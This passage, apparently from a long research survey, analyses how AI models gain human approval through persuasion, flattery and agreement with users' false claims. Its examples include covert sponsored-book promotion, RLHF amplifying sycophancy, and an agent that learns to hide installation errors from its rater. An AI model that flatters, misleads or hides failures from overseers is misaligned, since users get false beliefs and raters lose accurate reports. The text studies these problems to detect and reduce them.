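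The mediation model calculates each indirect effect by multiplying two estimates. Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per hundred words than humans. Each additional maximizer per hundred words was associated with 9.77 points more compliance, with the other mediators held equal. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives an indirect effect of 1.41 points.

| Part of Claude's advantage | Points | 95% interval |
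|---|---|---|
| Through maximizers | 1.41 | 0.72 to 2.69 |
| Through number of words | 4.84 | −1.42 to 10.89 |
| Through boosters, hedges and positive tone together | −0.05 | – |
| Through all five mediators | 6.20 | −0.20 to 12.43 |
| Direct effect | 1.73 | about −5 to 9 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 7.93 points, close to the 7.61 in the main analysis. Only the path through maximizers is statistically distinguishable from zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude owed some of its advantage to making extremely confident claims, but that path accounts for less than a fifth of the total. Length has the largest estimate, but its contribution could be anywhere from slightly negative to the whole advantage.

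The estimate for length is so uncertain partly because Claude and the human persuaders hardly overlapped in how much they wrote. Claude wrote about 622 more words over the quiz than a human persuader, which the reported standard error implies is a gap of nearly four standard deviations. Few humans can have written as much as Claude did even when it was unusually brief, so the statistical model has to extrapolate how persuasive a wordy human or a brief Claude would have been.

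The measure of certainty is also crude. It counts eight words but omits "definitely", which Liu and colleagues give as an example of a maximizer and which Claude uses repeatedly in their sample chats. They caution that their counts ignore context and that maximizers may stand in for other features they did not measure.

A bigger limitation for judging legitimacy is that the model predicts each person's overall compliance, which combines truthful and deceptive questions. The 1.41 points therefore include both cases where extreme certainty persuaded people of right answers and cases where it misled them.

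### Opposing effects for DeepSeek

A second experiment tested another model, DeepSeek v3, on 374 quiz takers, with 185 others working alone. It had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, on the two kinds of question that both experiments used. DeepSeek got more compliance than the human persuaders when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%), but not significantly more when it argued for right answers or overall.

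In the mediation analysis, the five mediators together raised compliance by 3.24 points, including 1.61 through maximizers and 0.96 through boosters, while the direct effect lowered it by 4.58. On this reading, DeepSeek's confident style raised compliance, and something the researchers did not measure lowered it.

These figures are inconsistent, however. The two parts add up to −1.34 points, but the reported total is −0.75. Both are negative, yet in the main comparison average compliance was 3.2 points higher with DeepSeek than with humans. Missing data or differences between the fitted models might explain the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't include an explanation. Participants were also not randomly assigned between the two experiments, so the opposing effects are best treated as a hypothesis.

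### Randomising the persuader does not randomise the words

The study randomly assigned quiz takers to Claude or a human persuader, but it did not randomize how often the persuader said "absolutely". That word choice could depend on the quiz taker and the question, which could also affect compliance, so the relationship between mediator and outcome may be confounded. Claude was explicitly instructed to adapt its style to its partner's tone, so a quiz taker who already agreed and said so emphatically might have drawn an equally emphatic reply.

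This could produce an indirect effect of the reported size even if certainty persuaded nobody. Suppose half of all quiz takers are agreeable and comply 80% of the time, and half are stubborn and comply 50% of the time, whatever words they read. Human persuaders use extreme words with 30% of agreeable partners and 10% of stubborn ones. Claude uses them twice as often with each group. Among people who chatted with a human, compliance would be 72.5% where extreme words appeared and 63.1% where they did not. Claude uses such words in 40% of chats and humans in 20%, so the mediation formula would credit them with

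(0.725 − 0.631) × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.019,

or 1.9 points, when the true effect is zero. The bias could also run the other way. If persuaders say "absolutely" mainly when someone resists, the analysis will underestimate its effect.

### Eleven ways to sell a book

The same difficulty affects a study with much richer measures. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Sponsorship was therefore unrelated to whether a reader would enjoy a book, and any extra choices it produced came from promotion.

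| Condition | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutrally described | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% |

Three AI models then coded every book description in the persuasive conversations for eleven strategies, and largely agreed with human coders on a test sample. For each conversation, the researchers calculated how much more often the chatbot used each strategy to favour sponsored books than to favour the rest. The strongest predictors of choosing a sponsored book were ways of talking down the alternatives. The chance of choosing one was 20.9 percentage points higher when the chatbot added caveats only to unsponsored books, 18.9 points higher when it described only unsponsored books flatly,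 and 11.8 points higher when it tailored the pitch to the reader's tastes.

Extravagant praise had no detectable association with success, but it may still have contributed. When chatbots were told to persuade openly, they gave such praise to nearly every sponsored book and almost no others, so there were few conversations without it to compare against. If a mediator hardly varies, its estimated effect can be near zero even when it is essential to the overall effect.

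The eleven strategies accounted for 11.8 of the 20.5 points by which open persuasion beat covert persuasion. With measures of language such as word count added, the mediators accounted for more than 90% of that gap. The analysis covered only the three conditions in which the chatbot was trying to persuade, so it does not explain why persuasion works or show how much the mediators contributed to the larger gap of 34 points between open persuasion and neutral description.

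Salvi and colleagues say that these coefficients are associations. They randomised the chatbot's instructions, so they know how the instructions changed its strategies, but the chatbot chose which strategies to use in each conversation. For example, a reader who describes her tastes at length gives the chatbot more information for personalising its advice, and she may also be readier to take that advice.

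### Information and accuracy in political arguments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to randomising a mediator. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model that tried to persuade them. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or supply facts and evidence.

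The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30-point shift in opinion. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their experimental conditions, and 75% among models that companies had already trained for general use.

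Hackenburg and colleagues compared averages for randomly assigned instructions instead of individual conversations, so their comparisons avoid the problem of a persuader adapting to its partner. The 0.30 estimate is the effect of a claim only if the instructions influenced people solely by changing the number of claims. That is unlikely, since a model instructed to tell stories differs in many ways from one instructed to cite evidence.

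The number of claims is also a poor guide to legitimacy, because it includes true and invented claims alike. More persuasive conditions tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

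The inaccurate claims may have been a by-product of saying more rather than what changed people's minds. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Settling whether inaccuracy itself persuades would require changing accuracy much more while holding the number of claims constant.

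### Crossing correctness with wording

A better experiment would randomise the mediators themselves. The developer would write four versions of the answer to each question: right or wrong, and in plain or persuasive wording. Each version of the answer would go to different, randomly chosen raters. Suppose their approval rates match those in the running example:

| | Plain wording | Persuasive wording | Effect of wording |
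|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Wrong answer | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| **Effect of being right** | **40 points** | **20 points** | |

Random assignment alone identifies all four effects, along with the 20-point interaction between correctness and wording, because it makes agreeable raters and hard questions equally common in every cell. Liu and colleagues' experiment randomised which answer the persuader argued for, which is half of this design. It did not randomise wording separately, only the persuader as a whole, with its habits of length, tone and argument.

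As before, the developer also has to count how often each model produces each kind of answer. Suppose the old model is right half the time and always writes plainly. The new model is right 60% of the time and uses persuasive wording in 70% of its answers, right and wrong alike. From the approval rates in the four cells, the developer predicts that raters will approve 87% of the new model's right answers and 61% of its wrong ones, or 76.6% overall. The predicted gain over the old model is 16.6 points. If the observed gain is 22 points, the remaining 5.4 must come from something the two factors do not capture, such as layout. The mediation analyses above offer no comparable check, because they calculate the direct effect as the remainder, which absorbs any errors in the other estimates.

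The design can also identify the natural direct effect of the wording without assuming cross-world independence. If raters don't write the questions, whether the old model gets a question right depends on the question and not on who rates it. For each question, the developer can look up whether the old model was right and compare approval between the wordings for answers with that same correctness. The average of these differences over all questions is the natural direct effect. In the earlier example with technical questions, this method would correctly predict 86% approval for the new presentation with the old accuracy, whereas the mediation formula gave 80%.

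"Persuasive wording" could mean extreme certainty, extra length or selective caveats, so an experiment would need a separate factor for each. The earlier cautions about rewriting tools, differences between editors and carry-over between ratings also apply.

The sample must also be large enough to detect the interaction. With the approval rates above, about 140 ratings in each cell would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point interaction. A five-point interaction would require about 2,200 in each cell for the same chance.

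Conversations are harder to control than single answers because each message depends on the last. One option is to have a program remove words of certainty from a random half of the model's messages before the reader sees them. The edited and unedited messages would then differ only by chance in what came before them, including how much the reader had resisted. The experiment would identify the effect of changing one message, including any effect on the rest of the conversation.

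Even this design would not show whether a response to wording is legitimate. Randomly assigning the wording removes any link between confident wording and accuracy, so the developer would have to check separately whether the new model's more confident answers are more accurate.

### Can compliance stand in for approval?

Liu and colleagues measured which answer people chose, Salvi and colleagues measured which book people picked, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far opinions moved. None of the three studies measured approval the way a company would record it.

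Compliance is a reasonable substitute when raters judge whether an answer is correct, as they did for Wen and colleagues, because in both cases a persuader has to change what someone believes. Researchers still have to compare the compliance rate with how often people would have chosen the same answer alone. Quiz takers without a persuader chose the right answer 70% of the time, so most of those who "complied" with truthful advice would probably have chosen it anyway.

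A thumbs-up is different because users lose nothing by giving one, and it need not express a belief about correctness. Someone may enjoy a flattering reply without acting on it, or follow blunt advice and resent it. In the book experiment, people who used any of the chatbots were more satisfied than people who used the search page. This was true even of the neutral chatbot's users, who were not significantly more likely than searchers to choose a sponsored book. Satisfaction could therefore rise without a detectable change in compliance.

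Compliance also did not show how much people valued what they had chosen. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions, even though open persuasion had more than doubled the share of sponsored choices. The researchers take this as a sign that participants were genuinely convinced. After they revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasive condition and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. Some people evidently objected to the influence once they knew about it, though most who had kept their book still kept it.

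The choice of outcome also complicates comparisons between studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including an earlier version of Liu and colleagues' quiz. It found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, but the results varied widely. Some studies measured compliance, others attitudes, and others how effective people thought a message was. When a study had more than one measure, Hölbling and colleagues preferred those closer to behaviour, because people's impressions of a message can overstate its influence. Those impressions may be more relevant to research on approval, since they are closer to what a rating records.

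A developer could measure both belief and approval in the crossed experiment by randomly assigning raters either to bet on whether the answer is right or to give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Wording misleads raters if it makes them bet on wrong answers. If it earns more thumbs-up without changing the bets, it raises approval in some other way, perhaps by being pleasant to read.

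## Flattery and agreement with the rater's beliefs

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and says she thinks it does. Muscle does not turn into fat, but a model that answers yes may still earn her approval, either because she enjoys agreement or because the answer matches what she already believes. Unlike length or confident wording, agreement depends on the user as well as the text, so the same sentence can be sycophantic in reply to one person and a correction in reply to another. If raters reward agreement, a reward model can learn to score it highly, and training can then make it more common.

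### Agreement in preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then used these comparisons to predict which answer people had preferred. It was correct for 71.3% of held-out pairs, roughly as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

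Changing one feature while holding the others equal changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped. The regression controls for truthfulness only as judged by GPT-4. Because users are often right, answers that agree with them are often accurate, so some of the apparent effect of agreement could come from accuracy that GPT-4 missed.

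Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated cases where agreement was appropriate from cases where it was not. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less. Community Alignment is a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

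| Claims in the prompt | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns valid claims, where agreeing is part of a good answer. Chatbot Arena's voters are a clear exception on moral questions. These figures do not adjust for other qualities of the answers, so they do not contradict the earlier regression.

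However, a reward model could learn to reward agreement with false claims even if no rater did so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many valid claims may learn that agreement is good in general.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

The next step is from the reward model to the trained model's behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of training that seeks high reward but penalises departures from the starting model. Write π(y | x) for the chance that a model gives answer y to prompt x. The best compromise is then

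π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z.

Here r is the reward model's score, and β sets how strongly training optimizes for reward. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a weight that grows with its score, and Z rescales the results so they add up to one.

Now take a prompt containing a false claim, and let g be 1 if an answer endorses the claim and 0 if it corrects it. The formula implies that

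change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(g, e^(β r)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the old model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights. When training is weak, the change is approximately β × Cov(g, r), so its direction depends only on the *reward gap*, the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones.

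Suppose the old model endorses the claim about muscle in 20% of its answers. Every agreeing answer scores 1, every correcting answer scores 0, and β is 1. The weights are 2.72 and 1, so the new share is

(0.20 × 2.72) / (0.20 × 2.72 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.40.

Training has doubled the rate of agreement without teaching the model anything new about muscle. Doubling β would raise that rate to 65%. At the original β, a model that started at only 1% would reach 2.7%, because this kind of training amplifies the model's existing tendency to agree.

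### The rater bias behind the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to rater bias, which they define as the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, this bias equals the reward gap. If the model fits only approximately, the gap is still positive when the bias is large enough relative to the error.

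Log-odds give great weight to lopsided results, so the bias can point in the opposite direction from the overall win rate. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are subtle and beat any correcting answer 60% of the time, while the rest are blatant and win 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so very weak training would make agreement slightly rarer. With β at 1, training would instead raise agreement from 20% to 25%, because the blatant answers would almost disappear while the subtle ones became more common. A developer who checked only the average scores would wrongly expect agreement to fall.

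To stop this growth, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false claim:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the muscle example, the penalty is one point, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the old one, the result is the closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced.

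The penalty prevents an increase but does not reduce the original 20%. It also requires a way to recognise false claims and detect agreement with them, perhaps from the model's internal activations. Agreement can be implicit, and training may produce answers that agree without triggering the detector. Shapira and colleagues have not tested how well their minimal penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

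### Testing the reward gap

They tested whether positive reward gaps occur in practice. They used trivia and other factual questions in which the user either suggested an answer or replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on human preferences, scored the answers. The gap was positive, meaning the agreeing answers had the higher average score, on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and results were similar across the three reward models.

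Correction therefore scored higher on most prompts. The figure for agreement is also uncertain, because the two sets of instructions may have changed the answers' tone and length as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. Some prompts are also questionable. In one of the paper's templates, the user suggests the correct answer, and one of its sample questions asks for the model's favourite colour.

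To test whether the gaps predicted behaviour, the researchers used *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap. This is partly expected because the same reward model measured the gaps and picked the answers. But the researchers used different language models to measure the gaps and to write the answers, so the gaps did not merely reflect one model's habits.

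A dependence on the prompts may also help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results with the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt users' wrong suggestions or repeat their mistakes about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes about poems and slanted its feedback towards what they said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings cannot be its only source.

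### Supporting the user or sharing the mistake

Raters can have different reasons for preferring an answer that agrees with the user. When a user says that muscle turns into fat, a rater who knows it doesn't may still prefer the agreeing answer because it seems kinder. Another rater may prefer it because she believes the myth herself, so she would choose the same answer even if the user had expressed no opinion.

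One experiment by Sharma and colleagues removes the pleasure of hearing one's own view confirmed by having someone else state the misconception. Crowd workers saw that person's message with a truthful reply and a sycophantic one, and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The sycophantic replies were unusually convincing because each was the best of 4,096 attempts. The experiment does not show whether workers who preferred the sycophantic reply already believed the misconception or were persuaded by the reply.

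Shapira and colleagues conjecture that agreement with the rater's beliefs matters most when people rate answers to their own prompts. Suppose 40% of the public believes the myth about muscle. Believers prefer the agreeing answer 90% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. Independent raters drawn from the public would choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons. If everyone who writes the myth into a prompt believes it, prompt writers would choose that answer in 90%. If the model starts at 20% agreement and β is 1, training on the independent ratings would raise agreement to 23%, while training on the prompt writers' ratings would raise it to 69%.

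Nobody has tested the conjecture directly. Chatbot Arena's voters, who write their own prompts, strongly prefer answers that agree with invalid moral claims, as the conjecture would predict. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, any of which could explain the contrast. A proper test would randomly assign the same pairs of answers either to the prompt's author or to strangers whose beliefs had already been recorded.

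Support for the user, like a warm tone, can be a good reason to approve an answer if the user asked for it. A rater who shares the user's mistake is trying to judge accuracy, and her evidence may even give her a reason to approve. But if good reasons depend on the facts, this path is still manipulative, because it rewards an answer for matching a common belief whether or not the belief is true. Telling raters to ignore friendliness might weaken the influence of support, but it would not reduce the influence of a shared mistake.

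### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters may also misjudge an answer because they cannot see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. She rates the agent on what she believes happened, so training favours the behaviour with the highest believed value, which may differ from its true value.

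Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points to the user and a failed one with a visible error message is worth −5. A failure with the message hidden is worth −8, because the user does not know anything is wrong. Doing nothing is worth 0, and installation succeeds half the time. If the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing, so she values a blank log at −0.8.

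| What the agent does | True average value | Average value the rater believes |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Training would teach the agent to hide errors unless the rater believed the chance of a hidden failure was above 62.5%, because silence would then look worse to her than an error message.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent gains approval while increasing the rater's average overestimate of its work, and it need not intend to deceive anyone. They call the other failure *overjustification*, in which the agent reduces underestimates but leaves the user worse off. For example, when the log shows no output, a rater may wrongly suspect that the agent skipped a task. The agent can reassure her by printing a long log that she would rather not read. They prove that, when what the rater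 sees depends only on what happened, if training on such ratings favours a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, it must produce at least one of these failures.

Overjustification is hard to place in any division between legitimate and manipulative paths. The long log gives the rater accurate evidence and a good reason to believe that the task is done, but the user ends up worse off. Approval can therefore rise through informative evidence even if the model hasn't become more useful.

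The analysis is mathematical, with small simulations and no human raters. It also shows that knowing exactly what raters believe does not always solve the problem. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was prepared to hide errors, so one cannot infer from ratings of that log how much the user would mind the difference. Training that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best policy in three of four simulated cases. Letting raters see more of what happened would address the cause more directly.

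### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which it later withdrew, shows what can happen when a company gives user approval more influence over training. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the model still more sycophantic.

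For example, suppose the main signal scores agreeing with a false claim one point below correcting it, while user feedback scores agreeing two points above. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback has 10%, agreeing earns 0.7 points less than correcting overall, and training makes agreement rarer. If the split is 60% to 40%, agreeing earns 0.2 points more, and training makes agreement more common. Only the weights have changed, and user feedback may still be useful on most other prompts.

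OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its later account added that routine behaviour tests had generally looked good, but that the company had no test specifically for sycophancy before release. OpenAI promised to add one and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests were positive.

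OpenAI presented its diagnosis as an early assessment. It did not publish the size of the approval gain or a comparison with the same update without the feedback signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

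They also found that AI judges told to value qualities such as supportiveness can reward agreement, as human raters can. In an experiment with a small Llama model, training on instructions that emphasised such values produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training on instructions that played them down.

### Do users prefer sycophantic models?

Several experiments have randomly assigned people to assistants with different levels of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read about a conflict in which most human judges had found the user at fault, then saw a reply that either endorsed the user's behaviour or did not. In the other, people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

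In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. In the live conversations, they believed 25% more strongly than the other group that they were right, and they were 10% less willing to make amends. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues expanded the work to three experiments with 2,405 participants and again reported less willingness to take responsibility.

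People also chose sycophancy when they could compare it with alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Of these participants, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them seem to have approved of how the conversation felt rather than of the advice.

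But more sycophancy does not always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first persona finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the persona with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

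Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of the personas. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accurate persona and 4.41 for the ordinary model. The sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the ordinary model on respect, trust or satisfaction. Perhaps the ordinary model was already so agreeable that further agreement added little.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so their results do not show people choosing wrong answers over right ones. Their instructions also changed both tone and agreement. Users may have disliked how the accurate persona disagreed, and a warmer correction might have pleased them as much as agreement did.

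### From a preference to a manipulative share

A reward gap, like a user's choice between two assistants, combines a liking for agreement with a liking for accuracy. When the user is wrong, an answer can have only one of them. Separating the two requires prompts in which the user is right as well. Suppose researchers keep a question and its right and wrong answers the same, vary only the view that the user expresses, and find these approval rates:

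| | Answer agrees with the user | Answer disagrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong answer | 60% | 40% |

Correctness adds 30 points and agreement adds 20. When the user is wrong, raters still prefer the correction, by 70% to 60%, so the reward gap is negative even though agreement has a large effect. The finding that correction scores higher on most prompts therefore doesn't show that sycophancy adds no reward on them.

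Now suppose a new model endorses users' false claims 50% of the time, up from 20%, and its approval on those prompts falls from 68% to 65%. The extra agreement raises approval by six points, but the extra mistakes lower it by nine. The manipulative path has contributed to approval even though approval fell overall. If one prompt in ten contains a false claim, the extra agreement adds only 0.6 points to approval across all prompts. It would add far more in an app where people mostly seek reassurance about their own behaviour.

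No study described here combined measurements of the mix of prompts, each model's rate of inappropriate agreement and the effect of that agreement on approval. Sharma and colleagues estimated how agreement relates to people's choices, but not how much it contributed to one model's approval gain over another. Shapira and colleagues measured reward models' scores, not people's approval. Cheng and colleagues randomised sycophancy, but they compared assistants designed to differ in it, not an old model with its replacement. Multiplying an effect from one study by a frequency from another would mix different raters, tasks and definitions of agreement.

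Together, the studies indicate that when a model is trained heavily on its users' approval, manipulation probably accounts for some of the rise in approval. They do not establish how much, and the share could differ greatly between a coding assistant and a chatbot that gives relationship advice.

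## Finding the paths inside the model

Experiments on sycophancy usually vary the words that users or models write and then measure the reaction. Researchers can also read and change any number that a network computes between the prompt and the reply. They can then use mediation analysis to find which internal components carry the influence of a user's opinion to the model's answer.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

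A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it. Some of these additions come from *attention heads*, components that bring in information from earlier in the text. The numbers a component produces for a given input are its *activations*.

*Activation patching* treats a component as a mediator. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and save the component's activation from one of them. They then rerun the other prompt with the saved activation substituted in and let the rest of the network run as usual. Any change in the output is an effect of that component. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues pioneered this use of mediation analysis in their 2020 study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They found that a small part of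 the network accounted for most of the bias and that components amplified or dampened one another's effects.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, applied the method to sycophancy, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose four-option science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user endorsed a wrong option. Let d be the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the user's option. They measured the effect of copying an activation from the plain run into the run with the opinion as

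recovery = (d after patching − d with opinion) / (d plain − d with opinion).

If d is 4 in the plain run, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 50%.

A component could matter because it carries the user's opinion or because it helps select whichever answer the model gives. To tell these apart, the researchers added a control prompt with no opinion and swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so the model gave a different letter but still answered correctly. In the control, patching the residual stream restored the original letter only from layer 17 onwards. When the prompt included an opinion, patching began to work around layer 12, so the opinion had arrived before the model selected an answer.

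Several early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the model answered trivia questions in its own words. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the original answer. In two other models, the opinion was spread over more heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also traces the clearest signal of sycophancy to a small set of heads. These heads attend more to the user's disagreement just before the model gives its second answer.

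### What a network can and cannot reveal

The patched run produces Y(a, M(a′)), the mixed outcome that defines natural effects, where a and a′ are now the two prompts. Nobody can observe that outcome when the mediator is a rater's belief. With a network, researchers can run both prompts from the same starting point and combine the results, so they don't need to assume cross-world independence. They can also handle a recanting witness, here an early activation that affects the output both through a given head and around it, by sending the value saved from one run through the head and the value saved from the other run around it.

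Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that even an exactly computed effect depends on which run receives the patch. Patching in one direction gives the pure indirect effect, and patching in the other gives the total indirect effect. In the running example, better accuracy was worth four points by one of these measures and two by the other. The difference is an interaction between the component and the rest of the network.

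This can change which components look important. When prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task that involved completing a sentence with the right name, the correlation fell to 0.15 in one version of GPT-2. Some heads in that task take over only when researchers disable the main ones, so patching heads one at a time can miss these backups. Chen and colleagues always copied activations from the plain run, which gives only one of the two values.

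Researchers also rarely state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Many of the papers treated a successful test, such as a change in behaviour after disabling a component, as proof of the whole causal claim.

For approval, the larger limitation is that the calculation ends at the network's output. It covers the route from prompt to text in a language model, or from text to predicted approval in a reward model. Neither route includes the rater's response to the text, which researchers still have to measure in an experiment. These studies also compare two prompts given to one model, whereas an approval gain comes from replacing one model with another.

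### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Researchers can look for a *direction* in the residual stream instead of patching a component. A direction is a combination of the stream's numbers that varies with some behaviour. A simple way to find one is to subtract the average activation when the behaviour is absent from the average when it is present. Researchers can then test whether the direction affects what the model writes by adding a multiple of that difference to the model's activations, which is called *steering*.

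In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found directions for three behaviours: agreeing with a user who is right, agreeing with a user who is wrong, and praising the user. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with false claims.

In early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed largely separate from both across the layers. The two kinds of agreement can therefore be told apart by the model's internal activity, even though they look the same in its written output.

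Steering the model towards agreement with false claims changed how often it agreed with them by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged only 1.0 point. This makes it less likely that the direction simply made the model state falsehoods, since steering should then also have reduced its agreement with users who were right. Steering was less selective on harder questions about common misconceptions, where it changed the intended behaviour 4.5 times as much as the others.

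These directions come closer to separating legitimate from manipulative routes than a count of agreeable phrases does. A developer could reduce agreement with false claims without making the model contradict users who are right. The praise direction is less useful for this purpose because Vennemeyer and colleagues did not distinguish deserved from undeserved praise. They also did not measure whether raters approved of the steered answers.

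### Removing a direction from a reward model

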